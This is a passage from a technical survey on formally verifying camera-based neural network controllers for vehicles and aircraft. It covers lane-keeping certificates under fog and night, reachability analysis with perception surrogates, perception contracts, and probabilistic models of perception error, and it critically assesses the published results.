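Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error on the grid and $\eta$ is the grid spacing. $L_1$ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and $L_2$ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. A pose between grid points is at most $\eta$ from one of them, so its estimate can differ from the tested one by at most $L_1 L_2\,\eta$. The pose also differs by up to $\eta$, which accounts for the added 1. The term $\delta$ is needed because poses very close together can produce identical pixels.

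This bound covers every pose in a chosen region instead of one photograph, which is a much broader guarantee than the aircraft proofs give. However, it requires a grid in six dimensions. Ten values per dimension make a million images, and halving the spacing multiplies that number by 64. The sign must also be fully visible, with no branch across it, for example, and only a limited number of pixels may differ from the calculated image.

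*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) computes a set of possible poses without a trained estimator. The method divides the possible poses into boxes and calculates in advance which pixels the target could cover for the poses in each box. When an image arrives, it discards every box inconsistent with the image and uses the positions of the target's corners to narrow down the rest. In tests on 138 real images of a slow-moving-vehicle sign from an event camera, which records changes in brightness, the computed set always contained the true pose. After basic noise removal, the method took 2.1 seconds per image and left an average of 1.17% of the original volume of poses.

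That percentage makes the result sound more precise than it is, because if the set shrinks equally in all six dimensions, each range is still about 48% of its original width. The search began with the camera 0.5 to 1.5 m from the sign and up to half a metre to either side, so almost half a metre of uncertainty would remain in both distance and sideways position. The guarantee also assumes that noise never erases the sign's edges and never affects more than 1% of the pixels, a limit the researchers took from their own measurements.

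The aircraft experiments show that verifiers can handle a detector with 23 keypoints and occlusions that look like real objects. However, a sideways tolerance of 4 m is wider than a typical traffic lane. Limits of 1°, 0.4 m and 2 m would be closer to what a car needs, but the joint method certified only 7 images at those limits. Comparing aircraft and cars directly would be unfair, though, because one pixel of error corresponds to a smaller distance on a car 30 m away than on an aeroplane much further off.

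Cars also vary in shape, but PnP takes the keypoints' positions on the object as given. If the car ahead is 30 m away and has tail lights 1.7 m apart, but the assumed 3D model has them 1.8 m apart, PnP will estimate that the car is nearly 32 m away. This error would occur even if the network located both lights perfectly and every proof about the keypoints held.

Luo and colleagues suggest also applying the method to pedestrian pose. The keypoint proofs would still apply, since a network can locate shoulders and knees the same way it locates wing tips. But the PnP step requires a rigid object, and a walking person's keypoints move relative to one another. An engineer would have to set the pixel limits another way, perhaps from how much an error in locating a knee or shoulder changes the predicted direction of the next step.

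## From bounds on single images to staying in lane

In the aircraft pose experiments, the researchers chose the tolerances themselves. A road vehicle needs limits based on the room it has in its lane, and these are easiest to calculate for a network that turns a camera image directly into a steering command, with no separate controller. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher calculated them for small networks of this kind in September 2026. They computed how far fog, darkness or low sun could change the steering command, compared this with the lane-based limit, and checked the results by driving in the CARLA simulator.

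### One number for the strength of fog

Ghalan and colleagues used two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial. For each, they trained one network on clear weather alone (the clear-trained network) and another on clear weather, fog, night and low sun (the mixed-trained network).

They captured images from the same camera position in clear weather and in each of the other conditions. The perturbation set for a condition is the straight line between its image and the clear one:

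$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{condition}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

This is an image hull with only two corners, so the strength $s$ is the verifier's only input.

Ghalan and colleagues replaced an analytic fog model with this blend. At $s = 1$, the blend is exactly the image that CARLA shows the network on a foggy drive, so the bound applies to the same fog the car drives through. A formula would match that fog only if it reproduced CARLA's rendering. The blend also works for night and low sun, which a fog formula cannot describe.

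### From lane width to a steering limit

A bound on steering is of little use unless it is tied to a limit that matters on the road. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) use a generator network to define sets of driving images, then check, for example, whether every image in a left-turn set produces a command to steer left. Even if every command passes this check, the car can still run wide if the command is too weak for the bend.

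Ghalan and colleagues derive their limit from the bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. If the front wheel points a small angle $\delta$ away from where it should, the car's heading drifts at a rate of $v\delta/L$, where $v$ is the speed and $L$ is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. After a time $T$ the car has moved sideways by

$$y = \frac{v^2 \delta\, T^2}{2L}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta_{\text{tol}} = \frac{2Ly}{v^2T^2}.$$

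The car has 0.668 m of room to either side. At 8.94 m/s (20 mph), with a wheelbase of 3.005 m and a horizon $T$ of 1.85 s, this gives

$$\delta_{\text{tol}} = \frac{2 \times 3.005 \times 0.668}{8.94^2 \times 1.85^2} \approx 0.0147 \text{ radians},$$

or 0.84°. If full steering turns the wheels by 70°, that is 0.0120 of full steering. The limit shrinks with the square of the speed, so at 60 mph it would be one-ninth as large.

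Unlike the lane, the speed and the wheelbase, the horizon is not a physical quantity. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it to the highway laps, using the steering bias at which the car began to leave its lane, and then used the same value on the arterial.

### Bounding a whole lap

The verifier is CROWN in its basic form. At each pose $p$ (here, a position of the car along the lap), it bounds how far the blended image can move the steering away from the same network's output on the clear image:

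$$\Delta_p(s) = \delta_p(s) - \delta_p(0).$$

A single bound over all strengths would be loose, so Ghalan and colleagues divide the range of $s$ into 16 pieces, bound each separately and keep the worst result. With four pieces, one of the bounds came out at 1.07 times the limit. Tuning the slopes of the bounding lines, as α-CROWN does, took far longer and barely improved the bounds, because the range of inputs was already narrow.

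They then average over the $P$ poses and issue a certificate if

$$\left|\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \Delta_p(s_p)\right| \le \delta_{\text{tol}} \qquad \text{for all } s_1, \dots, s_P \in [0,1].$$

Each pose can have its own strength. The arterial lap has 133 poses, one for every eighth control step, so even ten strengths per pose would make $10^{133}$ combinations. But the average is highest when every pose is at its own highest value, so the verifier can handle each pose separately. This takes $133 \times 16 = 2{,}128$ pieces, which run in a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as simulating one test drive.

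Ghalan and colleagues average the error over frames because the steering limit applies to a lasting error, and a spike that reverses within a few frames hardly changes the car's path. They had also tried using the worst single frame, but that rejected networks that drove cleanly and ranked two of the test cases in the wrong order, which no choice of limit could have corrected.

### Highway and arterial

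In clear weather the deviation is zero by definition, so those certificates carry no information. These are the other twelve results:

| Road | Network | Condition | Largest distance off course | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear-trained | Fog | 0.40 m | Yes |
| Highway | Clear-trained | Night | Left its lane | No |
| Highway | Clear-trained | Low sun | Left its lane | No |
| Highway | Mixed-trained | Fog | 0.11 m | Yes |
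| Highway | Mixed-trained | Night | 0.26 m | Yes |
| Highway | Mixed-trained | Low sun | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Arterial | Clear-trained | Fog | Left its lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear-trained | Night | Left its lane | No |
| Arterial | Clear-trained | Low sun | Left its lane | No |
| Arterial | Mixed-trained | Fog | 0.59 m | No |
| Arterial | Mixed-trained | Night | 0.30 m | No |
| Arterial | Mixed-trained | Low sun | 0.67 m | Yes |

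All six highway verdicts matched the driving results. The first is the most interesting because the network was trained only in clear conditions, and the verifier correctly predicted that it would handle fog.

On the arterial, four of the six verdicts matched the driving results. The verifier did not certify the mixed-trained network in fog or at night, although the network drove cleanly in both. Ghalan and colleagues found strengths of each condition, varying from pose to pose, at which the network's actual average bias was 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. The property is therefore false, and no sound verifier could have proved it, however tight its bounds. But a CARLA drive uses one strength for the whole road, and no single strength took this network over the limit. Real fog also varies along a road, but it does not take the worst value for the network at every point.

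The arterial verdicts also don't match how closely the car kept to its course with the mixed-trained network. It stayed within 0.30 m at night, which the verifier did not certify, and within 0.40 m in clear weather. In low sun, which was certified, its largest deviation equalled the available margin to the nearest centimetre.

Ten matches out of twelve is also less impressive than it sounds. Ghalan and colleagues started verification only after the mixed-trained networks had driven within the limit in all their training conditions, so six of the twelve driving results were certain to be passes. The simple rule that a network stays within the limit only in the conditions it was trained on would have matched eleven of the twelve. The verifier did better than this rule only for the clear-trained network in highway fog.

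The arterial does seem to be a harder road. Its tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 m, compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway, although more of it is straight. Ghalan and colleagues trained another 16 mixed-condition networks for it, in two sizes, and tested them over 83 laps against a stricter standard. None passed, and every network that reached the fog test failed it. Even the teacher model they learned from used 70% to 77% of the available room in fog. So although the refusal in fog was wrong about that particular drive, these networks do have little room to spare in fog.

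### Worse at partial strength

For the clear-trained network on the arterial, the average bias exceeded the limit at partial strengths of fog and low sun but not at full strength, so checking only full strength would have certified the network in both conditions. In fog, the bias was 0.69 times the limit at full strength and 1.01 times at a strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60.

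A network can easily behave like this, because its output need not change steadily between two images. Take a steering deviation of

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.5).$$

It is zero at both ends of the range and 0.5 in the middle, so tests at the two ends would find nothing wrong.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports related evidence from a network that detects drones, where most of the loss in performance came in light to moderate fog. Recall fell from 92% in clear air to 38% at only the second level of fog. This is a milder problem than the one on the arterial, because a test in heavy fog would at least have shown that the detector fails there, though not how little fog is enough to make it fail.

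The bias at partial strength does not explain why the car left its lane on the arterial, as Ghalan and colleagues say it does. The car drove in full-strength fog, where the bias was 0.69 of the limit, and left its lane on every attempt without ever meeting a strength of 0.41. The same applies to low sun on both roads. On the highway, no single strength took the clear-trained network over the limit, yet the car left its lane there too. So in three of the five failed test cases, the average bias in the conditions the car met was within the limit. Refusing these certificates was correct, but only because the verifier's perturbation set also contained harder images that the car did not encounter.

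We still don't know whether the car would leave its lane at partial strength, because nobody has driven it under those conditions. Ghalan and colleagues leave this to future work. The prediction for fog, 1.01, is also extremely close to the limit of 1. Shortening the fitted horizon by about a hundredth of a second would bring it down to the limit.

A direct test would render every scene in both clear and foggy conditions as the car moves and feed the network the blend at strength 0.41. Driving in thinner fog would not settle the question, because the blend, like the averages of clear and foggy images discussed earlier, leaves distant objects more visible relative to near ones than real fog would.

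### Where the proof ends

For any choice of strengths between clear and full, a certified network's average deviation over the recorded poses is proved to stay within the limit, at least in exact arithmetic. The claim that such a network will stay in its lane rests on an empirical criterion, which could fail in several ways.

Its horizon was fitted to some of the same laps it is supposed to predict, and the worst-frame statistic was rejected because it disagreed with the driving. The perfect highway score is therefore partly a product of these choices, and the arterial is the fairer test. Ghalan and colleagues report that every highway verdict holds over a 1.7-fold range of horizons, which includes the 1.5 s that drivers typically take to react to a surprise. The choice matters more on the arterial, where a horizon of 1.5 s would raise the limit by 52%. The worst strengths found for the mixed-trained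 network would then give 0.78 of the limit in fog and 0.80 at night, so those two refusals might well become certificates.

The verifier measures deviation from the network's own steering in clear weather, not from correct steering. If a network already steers 0.008 too far left on a clear day and fog adds another 0.008, the total of 0.016 is over the limit, but the verifier counts only the 0.008 from fog. Ghalan and colleagues rely on the clear-weather drives to catch the existing error. But on the arterial, the mixed-trained network strayed up to 0.40 m in those drives, which left 0.27 m of room at that point, while the steering limit allows fog to add the full 0.668 m.

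Averaging over the lap can also cancel errors that would not cancel on the road. Suppose fog pushes the steering to the left by twice the limit for the first half of a lap and to the right by the same amount for the second half. The average is zero, but under the bicycle model the car leaves its lane after 1.3 s. The average can also stay within the limit when large errors are all in one direction. If ten consecutive poses out of 133 are off by 13 times the limit and the rest are perfect, the average is 0.98 of the limit. Averaging over each 1.85 s stretch would fit the derivation better than averaging over the whole lap.

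The most serious gap is probably that the poses are fixed in advance. When a real car drifts, its camera sees the lane from a new position, and a good network steers back. Suppose the network corrects by $k$ for every metre the car is off course. A constant bias $b$ pushes the car outwards until it is $b/k$ metres off course, where the correction cancels the bias. With a bias at the limit of 0.0120, the car stays within 0.668 m only if $k$ is at least 0.018. Fog could weaken this correction by hiding the lane markings, without adding much bias at the recorded poses. That might be why the clear-trained network left its lane at 0.69 of the limit, but the study did not test this.

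Research on ordinary testing has found the same gap. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three steering networks on recorded simulator images and then let them drive in the same 90 scenarios. They allowed an average steering error of 2.5°, calculated from a lane offset of 1 m. The three networks drove unsafely in 76, 72 and 76 scenarios, and in 40, 57 and 53 of these, the error on recorded images had been within the limit. In one scenario the error was below 1° on every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 m because small errors accumulated. Ul Haq and colleagues averaged absolute errors, so left and right errors cancelling out cannot explain these misses.

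Their 2.5° limit may explain some of them. At 30 km/h for 2.7 s, a car travelling in a straight line 2.5° off course ends up 0.98 m to the side, which seems to be how they chose the limit. But a car whose wheels are 2.5° off keeps turning. For the same speed and time, the bicycle model with the CARLA car's wheelbase gives a limit of only 0.68°. Large errors on recorded images predicted unsafe driving much more reliably. Of the 76 cases in which the average error reached the limit, 74 were unsafe when driven.

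Results for networks that plan a path are more mixed. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared published scores on recorded data with driving scores in the CARLA simulator. For seven planners, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path did not correlate significantly with the driving score ($-0.36$). A score that combines collisions, staying on the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. The choice of statistic therefore matters a lot, which supports the decision to abandon the worst frame. But *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) found that the correlation drops sharply once a simulation runs longer than the planned path. As *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, recorded data test a network in situations an expert driver reached, not those its own mistakes lead to.

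A proof that covers those situations has to determine everywhere the car might drift and bound the steering there too. The verifier therefore needs a function that maps the car's position to the image its camera would capture there. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that a real camera does not provide such a function.

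## Closed-loop proofs that use a model of the camera

Reachability analysis is the standard way to cover every position a car might drift into. It starts from a set of vehicle states instead of a single one. The verifier bounds the images the camera could record from those states, then the network's outputs for those images, the controller's commands, and the states the vehicle could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from this new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, no drive that begins in the first set can become unsafe during the steps calculated.

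### Two steps along a lane

Take a car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.6 m wide, which leaves 0.9 m of room on each side. Let $y$ be the car's distance to the right of the lane centre, with negative values to the left. At each step the network estimates $y$ with an error $e$ of at most 0.2 m, and the controller moves the car back by half of the estimate:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.5\,(y_t + e_t), \qquad |e_t| \le 0.2.$$

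Suppose the car starts within 0.4 m of the centre. The simplest verifier bounds each quantity separately. The estimate lies between −0.6 and 0.6, so the correction lies between −0.3 and 0.3 and the new position between −0.7 and 0.7. In the second step, the bounds grow to ±0.9 for the estimate, ±0.45 for the correction and ±1.15 for the position. The last range extends outside the lane, so the proof fails after two steps.

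The car is perfectly safe, though. The calculation went wrong by allowing the car to be 0.4 m to the right while the controller corrects for a car on the left. Collecting the terms in $y$ restores the link between position and correction:

$$y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t - 0.5\,e_t.$$

The limits are now 0.3 m after one step and 0.25 m after two, and they approach 0.2 m. Because every position within 0.4 m leads to one within 0.3 m, the car stays within 0.4 m for any number of steps. A set that the vehicle cannot leave is called an invariant, and finding one gives a proof that holds for any length of time.

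With a real camera, the verifier cannot collect the terms, because the estimate comes from thousands of pixel values and the verifier has only loose bounds on how each one depends on $y$. Much of the work on closed-loop verification goes into keeping track of how the estimate depends on $y$.

The example also assumed the 0.2 m limit. Engineers have the network's weights and good equations for the car's movement, but no equation gives the image a camera records 0.3 m from the lane centre on a wet road at dusk. Without such an equation, the verifier has no set of images to pass through the network. Closed-loop proofs therefore rely on a perception surrogate, a simpler model that replaces the camera, the network or both.

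### Working back from tolerable errors

One solution is to leave out the images and calculate which errors the controller can tolerate. In the example, the car stays within its 0.9 m of room as long as $|y - e| \le 1.8$. At the lane centre, the network can be wrong by up to 1.8 m. When the car is 0.9 m to the right, the network can underestimate that distance by at most 0.9 m, which means it must not place the car left of the centre. A single limit for all positions would be stricter than necessary.

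Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, automated this calculation for a simulated electric car on a straight road. LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings, supplies the car's distance from the lane centre and its heading. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into up to 160 cells. In each cell $X_i$ they fitted a linear formula $A_i z^* + b_i$ that predicts the network's typical output from the true value $z^*$, so a constant bias does not count as random error. An optimiser then found the closest output to this prediction that would break the safety condition:

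$$r_i = \min_{x \in X_i,\; z} \big\| z - (A_i z^*(x) + b_i) \big\| \quad \text{such that } f(x, g(z)) \text{ breaks the condition.}$$

Any output closer to the prediction than $r_i$ is harmless. Together, these cells and radii form a safe abstraction of the network. The program checker CBMC confirmed that the controller's C code meets the safety condition for every output the abstraction allows. Hsieh, Li and colleagues developed the approach further in a 2022 journal paper, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*.

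This proof does not involve the network. To check whether the network's outputs stay inside the radii, Hsieh and colleagues tested it on simulated images from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. With the finest division, more than 90% of the outputs were inside the radii in several cells, but the share was very low near the lane centre.

In the lane example, the safety condition required that a combined measure of position and heading error never increase. If $y$ must never increase in size, then at 0.1 m from the centre the network may underestimate $y$ by at most 0.1 m, and at the centre it may make no error at all. Drifting from 5 cm to 10 cm off centre is harmless, so the low share there reflects a condition that is too strict.

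Even in the best cells, though, up to one output in ten violated the proof's premise, so the safety proof does not carry over to LaneNet. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the share as a probability of safety, because they spread the test images evenly over each cell and the modelled conditions, and images from a real drive would not be spread that way.

Later researchers call such a rule a perception contract. Miao and colleagues define it by two requirements. Let $M(x)$ be the outputs that the contract allows in state $x$, and let $R$ be a safe invariant set:

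$$\text{Conformance:}\;\; h(x,e) \in M(x), \qquad \text{Correctness:}\;\; f(x, g(z)) \in R \;\text{ for all } z \in M(x).$$

Correctness and conformance must both hold for every state in $R$, and conformance must also hold for every environment $e$ under consideration. Correctness concerns only the controller and the vehicle, so a verifier can prove it. Conformance involves the camera, and researchers have had to test it on data. Enlarging $M(x)$ makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

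Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, synthesised contracts for a lane-tracking electric vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows. They report that the contracts generalised well to images collected while the systems were running. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) extends the method to an aircraft landing (6 state variables) and a drone flying through gates (12 state variables). The analysis identifies the states and conditions in which the manoeuvre is safe, and can flag conditions that may be unsafe, such as a low sun. Li, Ji and colleagues also use contracts to find the operating conditions in which a vision-based landing system remains stable.

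A moving car cannot compute $M(x)$, because it does not know its true state $x$. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract. Given an output, they infer all the states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. For example, if the network estimates that the car ahead is 20 m away and the true distance could be anything from 14 to 25 m, the controller responds as if it were 14 m. In their cruise-control tests, runs with this correction took 2.8% longer on average. The researchers learned the reversed contract from data with a Bayesian neural network, which estimates its own uncertainty, so the set is not guaranteed to always contain the true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reports that a similar method let a quadcopter land safely despite significant errors in locating the landing pad.

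### Error rates in a Markov model

A fixed error limit is of little use for a network that is nearly always accurate but occasionally very wrong. A Markov model instead divides the vehicle's situation into a finite number of states and gives the probability of moving from each state to the others.

Suppose a car is near the right edge of its lane. In 96% of frames the network reports "right" and the controller brings the car back to the centre. In 3% it reports "centre" and the car stays where it is. In the other 1% it reports "left", and the controller steers the car out of the lane. The probability that the car leaves the lane before it returns to the centre is

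$$\frac{0.01}{0.96 + 0.01} \approx 1.03\%.$$

Programs called probabilistic model checkers do this calculation for models with thousands of states. In 2023, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a Markov model of perception errors to analyse camera-guided aircraft taxiing.

A perception network's error rates depend on the conditions it operates in. For the taxiing network TaxiNet, rates averaged over bright and dark conditions would be wrong for both. The 2025 work on scenario-based compositional verification therefore models each condition separately and then combines the models.

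In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) account for the uncertainty in error rates estimated from a limited number of images. They replace each rate with a Clopper–Pearson interval, and the model checker uses the worst values inside the intervals. If the tests in the lane example show only that "left" has a probability of at most 3% and "right" of at least 93%, the worst case is $0.03/0.96$, or about 3.1%.

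The method divides the vehicle's states into small tiles, collects network outputs in each tile and calculates the intervals. It then works out which tiles the vehicle could enter next. The result is a nested guarantee:

$$P_{\text{data}}\big[\, P_{\text{run}}(\text{safe}) \ge 1-\beta \,\big] \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The inner probability is over runs, and the outer one is over the datasets that could have been collected. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the claim is that at least 99% of runs are safe, with 95% confidence.

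Peper and colleagues tried this on two toy systems. In the first, a simulated agent heads for a waypoint that it locates with random error. For a start in the far corner, the model gave a lower bound of 69.1% on the success rate, at 95% confidence. In tests under unchanged conditions, all 1,000 runs succeeded. The bound depends heavily on tile size. In a separate comparison with the same agent, reducing the tile width from 1.0 to 0.75 raised the guaranteed rate from 3.6% to 69.5%.

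In the second system, a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from a noisy picture of the scene. The proof guarantees at least a 99.91% chance of reaching the top within 200 steps from starts such as position 0.2 and speed 0.07 per step, with the goal at 0.45. A car that kept this speed would arrive in four steps, so the result provides little evidence about how the system performs on long drives.

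The published algorithm's stated confidence level also seems too high, because it divides $\alpha$ among the possible outputs in one tile but not among the tiles. The hill-climbing model has 1,008 tiles, so a 5% error rate in each would allow about 50 of them to have a wrong interval. Dividing $\alpha$ among the tiles as well would fix this but widen the intervals. In a tile where all 100 test images gave the same output, the lower limit on that output's probability would fall from about 94% to 88%. The algorithm also checks the vehicle's movement only from the corners of each tile, so it could miss a change in the controller's command inside the tile.

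Models of this kind usually assume that errors in different frames are independent. Under that assumption, a network that fails on 1% of frames has a one in ten billion chance of failing on the next five. Real errors tend to persist from frame to frame, as with the sign classifiers, so such a run is far more likely.

### Writing out the geometry

Some scenes are simple enough for an engineer to calculate the image exactly. NNLander-VeriF, a 2022 framework for camera-guided aircraft landing, calculates limits on the image over a continuous range of camera positions and angles. It handles a single type of change, a rotation combined with a translation. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) allows several objects to move in different ways.

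They treat the scene as a stack of cut-out pictures. Each object has an image $Y_i$ and a mask $\alpha_i$, which is 1 where the object covers the background and 0 elsewhere. For one object in front of a background $Y_0$, the final image is

$$Y = \alpha_1 Y_1 + (1-\alpha_1)\,Y_0,$$

and each further object covers the result in the same way. The vehicle's state determines how every cut-out rotates or shifts. Suppose the road has a brightness of 0.3 and the car ahead 0.8. If the car's edge may or may not reach a certain pixel, the verifier must allow anything from 0.3 to 0.8 there. Pixels well inside the car or well outside it keep narrow bounds.

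The method uses DeepG, the tool described earlier for rotated and shifted images, to calculate linear bounds for each cut-out and its mask. CROWN then carries these bounds through the stacking formula and the controller's network. The resulting command limits are combined with the equations of motion to give the next set of states. Because the pixel bounds are linear in the objects' angles and positions, they preserve part of the link between the vehicle's state and its command.

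The tests used three standard control problems in which a motor balances or swings a pole, a pendulum or a two-part arm. With images of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the possible images took 4 seconds per step for the pendulum and 26 seconds for the arm. The sets of possible states remained informative for several steps. They widened fastest for the arm's second part, whose position depends on both joint angles. Estornell and colleagues measured how tight the sets were but did not prove a safety requirement.

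In these problems, drawing software produces the images in place of a camera, so the surrogate is accurate by construction. A street is harder to model because a real car shows more of its side as it turns, casts a shadow and reflects the sky. A proof that treats the car ahead as a flat picture whose size is inversely proportional to its distance would not cover any of these effects unless the engineer added them to the formula.

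### Learned cameras

A neural network can also learn to generate the images a camera would record. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how Katz and colleagues did this for a taxiing aircraft in 2022. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on images from the X-Plane simulator. The GAN takes as input the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two random numbers that account for differences between images taken in the same position. They then trained a smaller network to imitate the GAN and joined it to the network that estimates the aircraft's position.

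The joined network has only four inputs, so an ordinary verifier can handle it. Katz and colleagues divided the starting positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells and checked whether the aircraft, moving at 5 m/s, could leave a runway 20 m wide. Cai and colleagues have since verified the same system and added an emergency-braking problem from the driving simulator CARLA.

The two random numbers are a weakness because, like the generator inputs discussed earlier, they have no physical unit. Wide limits on them can also add images that no camera would record.

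*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* removes the random numbers, so its generator draws exactly one image $\hat I$ for each state. The training objective is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} w_i\,(\hat I_i - I_i)^2 + \lambda\,\|C(\hat I) - C(I)\|^2,$$

where $I$ is the real image, $N$ is the number of pixels and $C$ is the controller. The weight $w_i$ is high for pixels that change the controller's command when something covers them. The second term penalises images that lead to a different command. At a very high $\lambda$, the pictures became much less accurate while the commands stayed about the same. A generator trained this way would imitate what one particular controller responds to, and might be wrong for the next version of that controller.

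In the braking test, the car starts 6 to 8 m from a stopped vehicle at 6.0 to 6.4 m/s, with some variation in the strength of its brakes. It must stop without hitting the vehicle and no more than 3.5 m from it. For a set of smaller starting ranges, the bounds on the safety score were on average about a quarter as wide as with a GAN. On average, 78% of the remaining looseness came from bounding the images and the network, and the rest came from the car's movement.

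The verifier therefore splits an undecided set of starting states along whichever variable most changes the controller's commands over the whole run. In the braking problem, 53% of the splits were on brake strength and base deceleration. Neither is visible to the camera, but both affect how close the car gets and therefore what the camera sees later. After 800 seconds on a processor, this rule had decided 44% of the starting set, compared with 39% for the next best rule. These figures include states for which the verifier proved a failure.

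A proof that uses one image per state covers only one set of lighting conditions. Akinwande and colleagues reintroduce variation that an engineer can interpret. For the braking problem, their generator takes the sun's height above the horizon, from 0° to 90°, as an input. A proof over the full range covers the images the generator produces for every sun height.

The car starts up to 60 m from an obstacle at up to 30 m/s, and must stop in time. The verifier divides these starts into 10,000 cells. In each cell it first simulates thousands of random runs to look for a collision. If it finds none, it bounds the states forwards in time and splits the cell where the bounds are too loose. For the cells that remain, it also works backwards from the collision to find the states that could still lead to one, and shows that the car cannot be in any of them at some intermediate step. This backward step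 settled more than half of the cells proved safe for the grayscale GAN:

| Surrogate and verifier | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The network and controller add very few failures to those that are physically unavoidable. Even if the car braked as hard as the model allows, about 7.9 m/s², from the first moment, it would hit the obstacle from about 32% of the starting area. The verifier found 34.6% of the cells unsafe, and it counts a whole cell as unsafe if one sampled run from it fails.

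The complete result is for the grayscale GAN, the less faithful of the two surrogates. On frames from CARLA, its images had a typical error of about 47 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, compared with 30 for the colour world model. The verifier had not yet analysed any of the colour model's undecided cells except three, so their number reflects computing time more than a limit of the method. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total, or five months on one GPU.

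The perception network they verified for the colour images is also less accurate than the one originally released with the problem. Its average distance error is 0.38 m, compared with 0.17 m for the released design, which is larger and uses attention (the mechanism in transformers). In ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the smaller network and only 10 with the released design.

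The verifier lets the sun's height change freely at every step, even from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second, so the proof covers sequences that can't happen in reality. Cells that pass are safe under any sequence of sun heights the verifier allows. But the model leaves out rain, other traffic and other towns.

These are the image and network sizes for the main camera-based systems above:

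| System | Image | Network | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping, Hsieh and colleagues | 512 × 256, colour | LaneNet, not itself bounded | Unlimited |
| Two-part arm, Estornell and colleagues | 100 × 100, colour | Six fully connected layers | Several steps |
| Taxiing, Katz and colleagues | 16 × 8, grayscale | Small position estimator | 16 s |
| Braking, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* | 96 × 96, grayscale | About 37,000 parameters | 2 s |
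| Braking, Akinwande and colleagues | 32 × 32, colour | About 98,000 parameters, plus the controller | 11.9 s |

Only the lane-keeping study approaches the resolution of a driving camera, and it can do so because its proof does not include the pixels.

### Testing the surrogate against data

Each of these proofs depends on an assumption about the camera. A proof that uses a contract assumes that the network's errors stay inside the allowed sets. A proof that uses a Markov model assumes that the error rates are right and that errors do not persist in ways the model omits. A proof that uses an explicit or learned image model assumes that the model can produce every image that matters, or at least images that lead to the same commands.

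Data can support such a premise with a stated level of confidence. Suppose a verifier proves that a car stays in its lane as long as no estimate is wrong by more than 0.3 m, and an engineer then records 2,995 independent drives in which no error exceeds that limit. With 95% confidence, errors stay within the limit on at least 99.9% of drives from the same distribution, and the car therefore stays in its lane on those drives. The safety conclusion is now statistical, though the proof that connects the error limit to lane keeping is still exact.

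Counting frames instead of drives would give far more data but a weaker result. A braking run in the problem above has up to 238 frames. If 0.1% of frames exceed the limit, as many as 23.8% of runs could contain at least one such frame.

If the car also stayed in its lane on all 2,995 drives, those drives would support the 99.9% claim without any proof. The proof becomes more useful when the engineer changes the controller, because the data on the unchanged component remain valid, as with other contracts. But the engineer needs enough data for every position the new controller might reach, which is a good reason to sample tile by tile, as Peper and colleagues did.

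Fidelity scores for learned cameras do not provide such a guarantee. Akinwande and colleagues measure how closely the generated images match held-out frames, but an average pixel error does not limit the effect on the car. A small error in a critical part of the image could change the estimated distance by several metres. A bound on the difference between the network's estimates from real and generated images would be more useful. In the lane example, if the estimates from generated images are off by at most 0.2 m and those from real images differ from them by at most 0.1 m, the car still ends up within 0.3 m of the centre. An earlier version of the work on deterministic world models used conformal prediction to bound how far trajectories with the learned camera deviate from those with the original one. The current version leaves such a bound to future work.

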